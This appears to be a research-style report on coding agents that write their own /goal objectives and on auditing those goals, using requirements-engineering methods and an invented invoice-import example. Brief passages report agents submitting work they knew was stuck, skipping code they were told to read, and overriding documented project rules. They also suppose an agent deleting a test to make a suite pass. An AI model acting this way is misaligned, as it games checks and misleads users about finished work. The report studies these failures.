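# Coding agents that write their own goals: how those goals depart from what the user wanted, and how to audit them before a long run

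## How coding agents came to write their own goals

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Two of the best known are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. At first, users mostly steered these agents one message at a time. In the spring of 2026, both companies added a command, /goal, which gives the agent a standing objective and keeps it working, turn after turn, until a test of completion passes. Such a run can last for hours or days without the user present.

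Users can also let the agent write the objective. They make a short request, the agent interviews them, and it uses their answers to draft the text it will work towards. *User intent* is what the user, and others whom the work affects, want to be true once the work is done. The *written goal* is the text that the agent drafts and then pursues, including its stopping condition. *Goal drift* is any growing difference between user intent and what the agent is working towards. It can start during drafting, before the agent changes any code. A *goal audit* is a review of the written goal, its assumptions and its test of completion before the run starts.

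Software engineers had a version of this problem long before language models. Analysts wrote down something slightly different from what clients asked for, so the finished system matched the document but disappointed the client. Requirements engineering, the field that works out what a system has to do, has methods for finding such differences in the written requirements. These methods apply to a goal an agent has just written much as they apply to a long requirements document.

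### The /goal command in Codex and Claude Code

Users began the practice with what they called a Ralph loop, a short script that feeds an agent the same prompt again and again until the work is finished. Simon Willison noted on 30 April in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) that OpenAI had added its own version to release 0.128.0 of the Codex command-line program. Codex keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or uses up a set budget of tokens, the units of text in which providers meter usage. According to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026), the feature was experimental until 21 May, when OpenAI made it generally available in the Codex app, in the extension for code editors and on the command line, and promised that Codex would keep working towards a milestone "even across hours or days".

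Claude Code got its own /goal command in between. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) lists it under version 2.1.139, with the sample goal "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean" (a lint step is an automatic check for style and common errors). Later releases adapted the command for users who are away longer. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, Claude Code restores an unfinished goal when the user reopens a session, retries after a dropped connection, and checks on background jobs that have held up a goal for half an hour. A session can have one goal at a time, of at most 4,000 characters.

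In both Codex and Claude Code, the same text serves as the agent's instruction and as the standard for deciding when the run is finished. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes the goal as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. In Claude Code, setting a condition starts the first turn with that condition as the instruction. The products differ in who applies the *completion check*, the test, command or judgement that decides whether the run has met the written goal. Codex judges its own progress, while Claude Code uses a separate small model, the *evaluator*, to judge after each turn whether the condition has been met. In both products, if the text omits something the user wanted, the agent has no instruction to do it and the model applying the check has no instruction to look for it.

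Some prominent users adopted the new arrangement quickly. *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying "I don't prompt Claude anymore"; he writes loops that do the prompting. Osmani thinks this may be how people will work with coding agents, though he says he is sceptical and warns about token use. He adds that a year earlier, users had to write and maintain many scripts to build such a loop, but the products now include the parts.

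### From a short request to an unattended run

The user's first request usually has too little detail to guide six hours of work. Both companies advise users who have only a rough idea to let the agent question them. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends having Codex challenge the user's assumptions and turn a fuzzy idea into something concrete before it writes any code. OpenAI's page on prompting also suggests asking Codex to interview the user and then draft a goal "with clear success criteria".

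For larger features, Anthropic recommends a similar interview that ends in a longer document. The user gives a minimal description and tells Claude to ask questions with the built-in AskUserQuestion tool. In the suggested prompt, which the Substack author rickhigh reproduces almost word for word, the user asks Claude to skip the obvious questions, dig into the hard parts that the user may not have considered, continue until everything is covered, and then write a complete specification to a file. Anthropic considers specifications most useful when they can be read on their own, list the files and interfaces involved, state what the agent should leave out, and end with a test that the whole feature works. The user then opens a fresh session to carry out the specification and can set a /goal condition there, for instance that all the acceptance criteria in a design document hold.

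A fresh session helps because a model can attend to only so much text at once, and its performance falls as that space fills. A session that starts with only the specification therefore works better than one that still holds an hour of conversation. However, the new session does not include the interview. If the user mentioned in passing that the accounts team starts at seven, and the agent left that out of the specification, the new session will not have that information. Codex offers a comparable handover. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's release notes, records under version 0.169.0 of 13 November that the option to clear the context and implement a plan now gives the fresh session the full approved plan.

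Whether a person approves the text before the run depends on how the run is set up. Claude Code and Codex both have a plan mode, in which the agent explores and proposes before it builds. In Claude Code the user can open the plan in a text editor, change it, and approve it before Claude edits anything. A user who types a /goal has seen its text. But OpenAI's *Follow a goal* also describes a route with no separate approval, in which the user talks with Codex about what to build, then asks it to set a goal directly and start working. Codex does this through a tool call, a command that the model itself issues. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the source code by 60ke, quotes the tool's description, which allows Codex to create a goal only when the user explicitly requests one. That rule requires the user's consent to having a goal, but not to its wording.

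OpenAI tells users to think of the run as a background task that they don't need to monitor. In Claude Code, setting a goal doesn't by itself change what the agent may do without asking, so a user who wants to leave also turns on auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews commands and blocks the ones that look risky. The classifier may not block commands that serve the wrong goal, because they usually look like routine work.

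### Why Trail of Bits lets Codex write the goal

Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (July 2026) makes the best case for letting a coding agent write its own goals. Trail of Bits is a security firm, and Patch the Planet is its joint project with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source software, including heavily audited code such as Rust, curl and zlib. The tip the firm's engineers most often gave one another was to use Codex to help write each goal. They give Codex some context and a threat model, which describes who might attack the software and what that attacker controls, then tell it to write the goal. A few of them have stopped writing goals by hand.

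The engineers reason that Codex has more information about the target and its own tendencies than they can specify in advance. It can turn a threat model into testable criteria and name the code paths to examine first. They report that a goal drafted this way "tends to be tighter than one we'd write cold" and takes a fraction of the time. Any outcome can be satisfied in ways its author did not intend, and they found that Codex often spots these loopholes first. They now ask it to look for loopholes in its own draft, list the ways a future model might take shortcuts, and revise the criteria before the run.

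One of their examples shows how much an agent adds. It involves kubernetes-client, a library that programs use to communicate with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. In about thirty words, an engineer asked Codex to write a goal, based on the threat model, to find one critical flaw that would let a remote attacker run their own code. Codex returned about 170 words.

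| | The engineer's request | The goal Codex wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A single critical issue allowing remote code execution | Exactly one, critical and previously unreported |
| Attacker | A remote attacker; malicious remote users | A remote user or server that controls only network responses, Kubernetes objects the client fetches, or other remote data accepted in normal use |
| Conditions | Normal configuration | Normal or default configuration; reject any finding that needs control of local configuration, command-line arguments, environment variables, plugins, source code, credentials, administrator access or earlier code execution |
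| Where to look | Nothing stated | Build a threat model, then prioritise eight kinds of code path, among them parsing, archive extraction and login redirects |
| Proof | Nothing stated | Search known findings and open issues for duplicates, then produce a minimal safe demonstration |
| Stopping | Implied by "single" | Stop after one valid critical issue and write it to a folder |

Most of this is what a careful security engineer would have written with more time. The duplicate search and the demonstration turn a vague "find a bug" into something that a second person can check. But some of the additions are decisions that the short request left open. The engineer wrote of malicious remote *users*, and Codex added servers, which makes sense for a client library because it mostly receives data from servers. Codex also ruled out, in a subordinate clause, any attack that begins with control of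 the local configuration file. It may have copied that exclusion from the engineers' threat model. If it didn't, a team that receives configuration files from strangers would miss a class of bugs it cares about. The list of code paths is also surprising, because Trail of Bits prints this goal under the advice to define the outcome and say almost nothing about how to reach it.

The post is useful but limited evidence. It gives the judgement of experienced engineers who used the feature daily, on a project they ran jointly with the company that makes it. It doesn't compare hand-written and agent-written goals on the same task, or give a result for the kubernetes-client run. Its best-documented success is a pipeline that found every Rust bug the firm submitted through the project. The engineers deliberately kept the pipeline's prompts small. Each session got a one-sentence description of the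 risk behind a known critical bug and looked for others like it. Codex had found nothing when they gave it the exact root cause of a known bug, but a single sentence on the class of bug led it to many, of which they reported nine. A more specific goal is therefore not always better, and the engineers needed expertise to judge how specific to make it.

The engineers acknowledge that Codex pursues whatever outcome they give it, so "the run is mostly decided before the model starts". They can read 170 words of attack conditions and see at once what is missing. Someone who asks an agent to speed up an accounting job may not be able to spot what is missing from the goal, but has at least as much reason to let the agent write it.

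### Goals in requirements engineering

*Goal-oriented requirements engineering* is a family of methods that derive what software must do from the purposes it serves. This report uses the definitions from one of these methods, KAOS, which Axel van Lamsweerde of the Université catholique de Louvain developed with colleagues from the early 1990s. His 2004 keynote, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Enginering* [sic], defines a goal as a prescriptive statement of intent that several agents must cooperate to satisfy. "Agent" has an older and broader meaning here than in "coding agent" and covers any active component, whether a person, a device, another company or the software itself.

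Analysts build a model of the goals by asking why and how about everything they hear in interviews or read in documents. Asking why leads up from a request to the purpose behind it, and asking how leads down to subgoals small enough that a single agent can take responsibility for each. Van Lamsweerde calls such a subgoal a requirement if the responsible agent is the software being built, and an expectation if it is anyone or anything else. This report uses the plainer word *assumption* for an expectation, meaning a condition that the goal relies on, that people or systems outside the software must meet, and that the software cannot enforce. An assumption differs from a *domain property*, which is a fact about the environment that holds whatever the software does. For example, it is a domain property that an import cannot read a file before the file exists, but it is an assumption that the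 file will arrive on time, because somebody could deliver it late.

Three techniques from this tradition are relevant to agent-written goals. Goal refinement replaces a goal with subgoals that together are enough to achieve it, which exposes any missing subgoals. Obstacle analysis searches for possible conditions that would make a goal fail. Conflict detection looks for circumstances in which goals that are each reasonable alone cannot all be met.

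Van Lamsweerde's figures also indicate roughly how much work used to separate an interview from an agreed document. By 2004 a university spin-off had applied KAOS in about twenty industrial projects, from air traffic control to supermarket discounts, and a medium-sized project took three to eight person-months. Interviews accounted for 16 percent of the effort, writing up transcripts and studying other sources for 27 percent, and modelling for 33 percent. Checking the model with the people concerned, negotiating alternatives and revising took another 9 percent. An agent that interviews a user and drafts a goal does all of this in one sitting. Those projects covered whole systems with dozens or hundreds of goals each, so a smaller task such as a faster import shouldn't need months of analysis. But analysts noticed omissions during the middle steps, and a user working with an agent sees little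 between the questions and the finished text.

Most of the industrial KAOS projects used no formal logic, and van Lamsweerde found that using the method's patterns informally still helped identify missing goals. He was judging his own method, mainly by customer satisfaction, so this is testimony rather than measurement. Still, it suggests that a page of plain questions can reveal some missing goals without the effort of formal analysis.

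### An invented example: the morning invoice import

The following case is invented, and its facts stay the same throughout. A company's bank sends a file of transactions every morning, which arrives by 6:45. The finance staff need correct invoices on their screens at 7:00. The import that turns the file into invoices has become slow, and a user asks a coding agent to make it faster. After an interview the agent writes this goal:

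> The 50,000-row staging file imports in under 5 minutes, all tests in tests/import pass, and nothing outside src/import changes.

The staging file is a sample that developers use for testing. The real file, the one that arrives in production, has 200,000 rows.

This is a respectable goal by either company's advice. It has a measurable end state, a stated check, and a constraint on what must stay untouched. It is about one-thirtieth as long as Claude Code's 4,000-character limit allows. But someone who reads only the goal can't see its defect, because it doesn't mention the seven o'clock deadline or the size of the real file.

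### What has to follow from what

A way to find the defect comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who set it out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They separate the statements that matter in a project into requirements, domain knowledge and specification. The requirements, R, describe the world as the client wants it to be. The domain knowledge, K, describes the world as it is, regardless of what the software does. The specification, S, describes how the software is to behave where it meets the world, in terms of things it can observe or control. The specification is good enough only if

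K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts the domain knowledge K and the specification S must also accept that the requirement R will hold. Engineers call this derivation a satisfaction argument. Zave and Jackson also require K and S to be consistent with each other, because a contradiction entails everything, including R. Somebody must also check that K is true of the real environment and that R is what the client wants, since the derivation cannot establish either.

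In the invented example, R is "the finance staff have correct invoices on screen at 7:00", and the agent's written goal takes the place of S. The fit is loose because an agent's goal mixes statements about the software with instructions about the work, such as which folders to leave alone. K must then contain everything else that has to be true for meeting the goal to achieve R. The bank must deliver by 6:45, which in KAOS terms is an assumption about another party. The import must start promptly, and the imported invoices must appear on the screens. If the tests pass, the invoices must be correct. If the staging file imports quickly, the production file must also import quickly enough.

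That last premise fails. If import time grows in proportion to the number of rows, an import that takes just under 5 minutes for 50,000 rows takes just under 20 for 200,000. It starts at 6:45 and finishes at about 7:05, when the staff are already at their desks. The argument holds only if K contains the false statement that the two files are of similar size. Nobody asserted that statement. The agent introduced it by choosing a convenient file to measure against. Writing the argument out forces someone to state such premises, so that a person who knows the production file can object.

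### Two gaps

A run can go wrong in two ways. Meeting the written goal, given the facts about the world, can fail to produce what the user wanted. The agent, or the software it produces, can also fail to do what the goal says.

An agent's behaviour can differ from its goal. Trail of Bits found that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even after explicit instructions to read all of it, so the firm's engineers built a tool, aicov, that records which lines the agent has read. In the invented invoice example, the agent would also depart from its goal if it sped up the test suite by deleting a slow test in tests/import. Its own goal forbids that because the folder lies outside src/import, and a reviewer can catch the deletion by comparing the changes with the goal.

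The late invoices are the other kind of failure. The agent can bring the staging import down to four minutes and fifty seconds, pass every test without cheating, touch nothing outside its folder, and truthfully report complete success. An evaluator that checks the work against the written goal will pass it. More obedient models and stricter evaluators make the agent follow the written goal more closely, which doesn't help when the goal itself differs from what the user wanted. A more capable model may help by asking a better question in the interview, such as how many rows the real file has or why the import needs to be faster. The user may well know both answers, and in this invented case either one would have changed the goal.

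## Gathering requirements: what the interview can miss

In the hypothetical invoice case, the agent finished its interview without learning about the seven o'clock deadline or the size of the real file. In an interview before a long run, the agent has to learn the purpose of the request and then the details of what to build. It also has to find out who else the work affects and combine the answers with constraints it can read in the code.

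### Asking why and how

*From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) illustrates the why and how questions of KAOS with a nuclear power plant's safety injection system. Suppose the software must switch on the injection signal when water pressure falls below a set point. Asking why reveals the purpose, which is to inject water when the plant loses coolant. Low pressure is only a sign of lost coolant, so the software serves its purpose only while low pressure coincides with a loss of coolant. An analyst who never asked why would have no reason to write that condition down, so nobody would check it.

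Asking how a goal will be met can reveal that it depends on someone the original request didn't mention. The plant's engineers don't want injection during a normal start-up, but the software can't detect when the plant is starting up. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore have a human operator press one button when start-up begins and another when it ends.

In the invented invoice example, one question, "Why does the import need to be faster?", would have revealed the deadline. The user would have answered that the finance staff, whom the request didn't mention, need correct invoices on their screens at 7:00. To find out how the invoices will get there in time, the agent can then ask when the file arrives, how many rows it has, and what happens between the end of the import and the moment an invoice appears. If the agent had instead asked "How fast should it be?", the user could have replied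 "five minutes" without explaining why.

An agent can also ask why too often. It can reasonably stop once a different answer would no longer change the work. Asking why the staff need their invoices at 7:00 might uncover an earlier deadline, but asking why the company wants to be paid won't help the agent write the import.

### OSFoundry's loop of analysis and questions

An agent can identify some questions only after reading the code. *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for developing operating systems that is designed around this fact. Its specification agent first reads the developer's request alongside the relevant code. It locates the components that the change affects, infers the unwritten rules the code follows, and notes what is missing or contradictory. Then it "grills" the developer with focused questions about the unresolved points. It returns to the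 code after each answer, because the answer may expose another dependency or ambiguity. This continues until the agent and the developer agree on the intended behaviour, the limits of the task and its constraints.

The agent then writes a specification of how the software must behave and a plan for the task. The plan lists goals and non-goals, the parts of the system that may change, and the criteria for success. One example concerns the Linux kernel's pool of flow labels, which are tags for network traffic. All network namespaces (isolated network environments, such as those of separate containers) share this pool. The plan's first goal is to stop one unprivileged namespace from exhausting the pool and leaving none for the others. This goal gives the reason for the change, whereas a bare request might have been only "add a limit per namespace". The non-goals rule out new settings and changes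 to the existing interface. Writing non-goals down lets a later reader tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

Before coding starts, the specification agent checks both documents for omissions and contradictions. The program that runs the sequence pauses for the developer's answers at this stage and again after code review, when the developer can revise the plan. The work in between can run unattended.

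Zhang and colleagues found their tool 1.8 times as accurate as Codex with GPT-5.5 on 11 Linux bug-fixing tasks. The tool also has a knowledge base, a test environment and a separate review agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. The stopping rule also has a weakness, because it requires only one developer and one agent to agree. That may be enough for a kernel change, where the developer often knows who depends on the interface. In the invented invoice case, the user and the agent could agree on every requirement without the finance staff, who would object, ever seeing them.

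### Whether agents ask, investigate or guess

The closest test of an interview followed by an unattended build is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each paying at least $4,000, and withheld part of the requirements from the agent. The agent could inspect the supplied files and question a simulated client, a second model with the complete requirements, with no limit on the number of rounds. The agent then built the software with no further contact. A task counted as a success only if every acceptance test passed.

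GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 6 percent of the tasks without an interview, 49 percent with one, and 75 percent when it had the complete requirements from the start. Part of the gain from the interview probably comes from mundane details such as input and output formats, which the tests depend on and an agent can't easily guess. Still, the interview closed more than half of the gap between 6 and 75 percent.

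The agents decided when to stop asking questions, and they stopped when the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The simulated client answered within the scope of each question, whereas a talkative human might have volunteered more. When Li and colleagues later quizzed the agents on requirements that the client had disclosed in full, 3 to 6 percent of the answers were still wrong and another 2 to 15 percent were incomplete.

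An agent also has to notice that it needs to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 coding and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each: missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions. Only a simulated human could resolve them. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask. OpenAI's models seldom asked and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more of the gaps in the database tasks, but it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

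Those models are now several releases old, and the habit seems to be trainable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller open model for asking about real gaps, and it got better at both asking questions and finishing tasks. Training on database tasks alone improved its questions on coding tasks.

The two benchmarks' results seem to conflict on when to ask, but both fit a loop like OSFoundry's, in which the agent explores, asks questions and explores again, and settles the requirements before it writes code. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11 percent when it had only the written task, which favours asking during the work. Li and colleagues, however, found that Luna's success rate fell from 49 to 26 percent when it could keep questioning the client while coding. They suspect that agents confuse outdated assumptions with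 current requirements.

An early interview will still miss requirements that people think of only later. In the recorded conversations between Upwork clients and freelancers, an average of 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came out later, when an unattended agent would already be working.

### Requirements the user has not thought of

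In the cases so far, somebody knew the missing facts. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studies requirements that the user doesn't know about. In its leading example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a retry would charge the customer twice. The user never thought to say "charge each order once", and probably wouldn't have mentioned it if asked for other requirements.

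Their model separates what the task requires, what the user states and what the agent infers. The project fixes a set of true requirements, R = {r₁, …, rₙ}. For any finished state x of the project, rᵢ(x) is 1 if x satisfies that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is the product

U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x),

so one unmet requirement makes the whole outcome 0. The stated requirements, R̃, express the user's partial and possibly mistaken understanding of R. The inferred requirements, R̂, are the agent's working estimate. It starts from the instruction and changes as the agent reads files, runs experiments and hears from the user.

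An agent that follows instructions literally keeps its own version of the requirements (R̂) equal to what the user stated (R̃). It learns of a missing requirement only after it has delivered something and the user has seen the damage and sent a new instruction. An agent can also read the payment logs before it delivers anything, and so move R̂ towards the full requirements (R) without being told. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" if its work satisfies all of R while the user's instructions are still incomplete.

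The TiGanEval benchmark measures this with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements that the agent can discover from the project. The opening instruction covers at most two of the five, and in 39 percent of the tasks it covers none. The agent may deliver up to four times. After each failure, a simulated user observes one consequence, such as a double charge, and writes a new instruction.

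Eight frontier models met all five requirements in 61 to 83 percent of tasks when given complete instructions, but in only 3 to 28 percent on the first delivery when given partial ones. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64 to 11 percent. Investigation helped. When the prompt told the models to treat the instruction as evidence, they met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the individual requirements than when it told them to execute the instruction literally. A separate planning phase didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tried with it, often because the agent stopped exploring too soon and wrote a plan that covered only part of the task.

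Liu and colleagues then examined 100 failed runs. In 72, the main fault was how the agent handled evidence about the requirements. In 25, the agent replaced a documented project rule with one of its own, and in 21, a test run printed the violation but the agent never fixed it. The models also kept a smaller share of their full-instruction score on the research tasks than on the software tasks. A violated software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs something, but the agent often has to find a violated research requirement by reading. An agent mostly reads during an interview, so it may miss more than one would expect from the software results.

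Liu and colleagues had annotators review 100 recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. In 56 percent of the sessions, the first instruction lacked something that later proved necessary. The annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52 percent of the useful later requirements from what came before them, but could not reasonably have inferred the rest. Some of the clues were errors and results that appeared during the work, so an agent limited to an interview could have inferred fewer. A real request can contain both gaps that a person must fill and gaps that the project can fill, and the agent doesn't know in advance which it is facing. HiL-Bench contains only the first kind and TiGanEval only the second.

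### Signs of a poor interview in the transcript

Before the run starts, a user can often tell from the transcript that an interview went wrong. The examples in the last column come from the invented invoice case.

| What went wrong | Sign in the transcript | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked about implementation and never about purpose | Questions cover libraries, file layout and test commands, and no answer contains a reason | The agent asks whether to insert rows in batches or run several workers |
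| The user accepted a default without thinking about it | The user replies "fine" or "whatever you recommend", and the agent's proposal goes into the goal | The agent proposes timing the import on the staging file, and the user says "OK" |
| Affected people were absent | No other person, team or outside company comes up | Neither the finance staff nor the bank appears |
| The question created the preference | The user had no view, then repeats the agent's wording as a wish | The agent asks whether under 5 minutes would be good, and the user now "wants" 5 minutes |
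| The user got tired | Answers shrink, and the agent closes without a summary | The user says "just start" before the agent has asked about file sizes |

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) saw several of these problems when GPT-4o interviewed people, mostly computer science students, who played the owner of a ski resort or a hair salon. In 33 interviews, the better of two versions drew out 61 percent of the requirements in full and another 13 percent in part. The chatbot's suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. For example, it asked whether the owner would like appointment reminders, loyalty programmes or feedback collection, and an owner who says yes may not have wanted a loyalty programme until asked. In another interview, a participant couldn't describe how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, so the chatbot wrote the scenario itself.

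The other version, which had detailed interview guidelines, introduced fewer new ideas but also drew out fewer requirements. Suggestions can help, since people can often recognise a preference they couldn't have named. An agent could ask an open question first and offer options only if the user has no answer. The transcript would then show which wishes the user stated before the agent suggested any.

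When participants signalled that they were short of time, both versions wrapped up quickly, skipping the summary and the question about who else might have useful knowledge of the project. An agent that asks about other people at the start would at least get that question in before the user tires. The evidence on fatigue is otherwise thin, because the simulated clients in most benchmarks never lose patience. Trinh and colleagues approximate the burden of too many questions by scoring agents on the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that reveal a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the questions reveal). An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four gaps out of five has a recall of 0.8 but a precision of 0.08, and scores 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 0.145.

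Trained human interviewers make many of the same mistakes. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, had an analyst check 30 questions from such interviewers against 14 common errors. The interviewers failed to examine an unspoken assumption in 19 cases and failed to look for alternatives in all 30, though that is a lot to expect of a single question. When the researchers told GPT-4o which error to avoid, raters preferred its question to the analyst's in 68 percent of 128 comparisons. Listing the common errors in the agent's instructions therefore seems worthwhile, although the raters judged single questions, not whole interviews.

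Without such guidance, models tend to open with generic questions and have trouble uncovering unstated needs, according to *From Chat to Interview* (2026). In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), model interviewers did moderately well on unstated needs about content and interaction, but in almost every setting they uncovered less than 1 percent of those about visual style. A user who cares how the invoices look will probably have to bring it up without being asked.

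### Whether a capable agent should ask less

Liu and colleagues want agents to satisfy requirements "even when the user is not yet aware of all of them". An agent can't learn what the user doesn't know by asking questions, and the questions take up the user's time. Engineers at Trail of Bits similarly found that Codex had more information about the target than they could write down. On this view, a better model should need less input from the user.

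Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the more software AI can generate, the more depends on a good specification from people, because one misreading can spread through code, tests and documentation at once. They use the term "specification overfitting" for software that closely satisfies its explicit specification but still fails to solve the problem, as in the invoice example. They ran no experiment to support their argument, and they understate what models can do when they write that models don't infer an organisation's implicit objectives. The models in TiGanEval did infer some unstated requirements. Their concern about spreading misreadings still applies to unattended work, because tests that rest on the same wrong assumption as the code will pass.

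A wrong inference does less harm when somebody is there to notice it. In TiGanEval, Kimi K3 succeeded on 22 percent of tasks at its first delivery and on 59 percent within four deliveries, with a user reacting after each failure. Nobody reacts to an unattended run until it ends, so the 22 percent figure is more relevant there.

A rough calculation also favours asking. Let p be the probability that an inference is wrong, C the loss if it is, and q the burden of asking the user. The agent should ask when p × C is greater than q. If a wrong inference wastes an eight-hour run and the question takes a minute to answer, the agent should ask when p is above 1/480, or about 0.2 percent. A person's minute is worth more than a machine's, so the real threshold is higher. But C can also include harm such as a double charge, and the benchmarks give little reason to think that agents' guesses are right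 98 or 99 times in 100. Because q rises as the user tires, the agent should limit its questions and probably start with the guesses that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

Many of those guesses concern purpose, deadlines, priorities and other people, which the code often doesn't record. To find out how the system behaves now, the agent should usually read the code or logs rather than ask the user. Li and colleagues told their interviewing agents to treat existing behaviour as evidence of what the client wants from the new software, but not as proof. In the payment example, a good agent would read the logs, tell the user that a plain retry would charge some customers twice, and write the rule it had inferred into the goal, where the user could correct it.

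So far, the client's answers have been no less useful to more capable models. In SWE-Clar, Claude Opus 5 obtained full details of 261 hidden requirements and completed 63 percent of the tasks, while GLM-5.3 Flash obtained full details of 172 and completed 39 percent. In the invented invoice case, a stronger model might guess from the file's arrival at 6:45 that somebody wants the invoices early, but it would still have to ask who wants them and by when.

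## Checking that the written goal would deliver what the user wanted

After the agent drafts a goal from the interview, the user can test it before the agent changes any code. The user imagines that the run has satisfied every clause of the goal and asks whether they would then have what they wanted. Goal refinement, the KAOS technique for replacing a goal with subgoals, lets the user answer clause by clause. The user can write the purpose of the work at the top and the draft's clauses underneath, then look for anything the purpose needs that the clauses don't provide.

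### AND-refinement and OR-refinement

An AND-refinement breaks a parent goal into subgoals, and achieving all of them is enough to achieve the parent. An OR-refinement gives the parent several alternative sets of subgoals, and achieving any one set is enough.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* gives an example of AND-refinement, in which the subgoals must together entail the parent goal. An ambulance service must respond to a call by mobilising, in less than 3 minutes, an ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes. The subgoals are to file the incident, allocate an ambulance and mobilise the allocated ambulance. If the allocation subgoal required only an available ambulance, dispatchers could satisfy all the subgoals with a vehicle half an hour away. If each subgoal had its own two-minute limit, the three steps could take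 six minutes in total and miss the 3-minute limit.

OR-refinement is useful because a user's request often names only one way of achieving the purpose. In the invented invoice example, the finance staff could get their invoices by 7:00 if the import ran faster or if the bank sent its file earlier. A coding agent can't renegotiate with the bank, but the user may prefer calling the bank to starting a long run. In the industrial projects that van Lamsweerde described, decision makers paid special attention to such alternatives.

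### Three conditions for a correct refinement

A precise definition appears in van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*. Let G be the parent goal, G₁, …, Gₙ its subgoals, and Dom the domain properties. The subgoals correctly refine G if they meet three conditions:

- Completeness: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ G
- Consistency: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊭ false
- Minimality: without any one of the subgoals, the others and Dom no longer entail G

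The symbol ⊨ means that G holds in every course of events in which everything on the left holds. Completeness is therefore the same satisfaction argument applied to one parent goal and its subgoals. The subgoals include both requirements on the software and assumptions about other people and systems.

The consistency condition rules out drafts that nobody could satisfy. Suppose the invented goal required the import to finish by 6:40, but the bank never sent its file before then. Those two statements would contradict each other, and a contradiction automatically passes the completeness condition.

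Checking for minimality exposes clauses that don't serve the parent goal. In the invented example, the finance staff could have their invoices on time even if the agent changed files outside src/import. The restriction on those files probably serves a goal that nobody wrote down, such as keeping the rest of the system stable. Van Lamsweerde calls a requirement pertinent if a satisfaction argument for at least one known goal uses it, so the user can ask the agent which goal each leftover clause serves. If there isn't one, the agent may have invented the clause, and the agent would work under a restriction that nobody wanted.

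These conditions apply only to the goals and domain properties that someone has identified, so a draft can pass all of them and still miss a purpose that nobody mentioned.

They also treat every goal as either satisfied or not. Van Lamsweerde reported that several industrial projects lacked a simple, precise way to reason about goals that hold in only some percentage of cases. If the finance staff could tolerate late invoices one morning a month, the user would have to write that into the parent goal before testing the draft against it.

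### Refinement by milestones and by cases

An analyst could use a theorem prover to check whether a goal's subgoals are complete, but that takes an expert, and a failed proof reveals little about what is missing. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) instead provides a catalogue of common patterns for breaking goals into subgoals, each with a proof that analysts can reuse. An analyst matches a partial set of subgoals against a pattern, and any subgoal in the pattern that has no counterpart may be missing.

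The milestone pattern splits a goal into two subgoals, one leading from the starting point to an intermediate state, the milestone, and the other from the milestone to the target. Analysts can repeat the split to build a chain. In the invented example, the chain runs from the file's arrival to the start of the import, then to finished invoices, and finally to invoices on the screens. The agent's draft covers only the link from the start of the import to finished invoices. The parent goal also has a deadline, so the times allowed for all the links must total no more than 15 minutes, from 6:45 to 7:00.

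The case pattern applies when progress depends on a further condition. In van Lamsweerde's example, a train on one block of track must eventually reach the next block. Let C mean that the train is on its current block, D that the signal is set to go, and T that the train is on the next block. The symbol ◇ means "at some future time", and C W T means that C continues to hold unless T becomes true. The parent goal is C ⇒ ◇T, and the pattern gives it these subgoals:

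- C ⇒ ◇D: while the train is on the block, the signal will eventually change to go.
- C ∧ D ⇒ ◇T: a train on the block with the signal at go will eventually reach the next block.
- C ⇒ C W T: the train stays on its block unless it reaches the next one.

An analyst could easily write only the first two subgoals and think the refinement complete. But the train might roll back to the previous block before the signal changes, and the signal would then turn to go with no train waiting. The subgoal about staying put rules this out, because a train that has not reached the next block will still be waiting when the signal changes, and will then move on.

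The same pattern fits part of the invented invoice import. The import must start once the bank's file is in its folder, and an import that starts with the file there must produce the invoices. The pattern also requires the file to stay in the folder until the invoices exist. If another job removed the file before the import read it, the import could start on time and have nothing to read.

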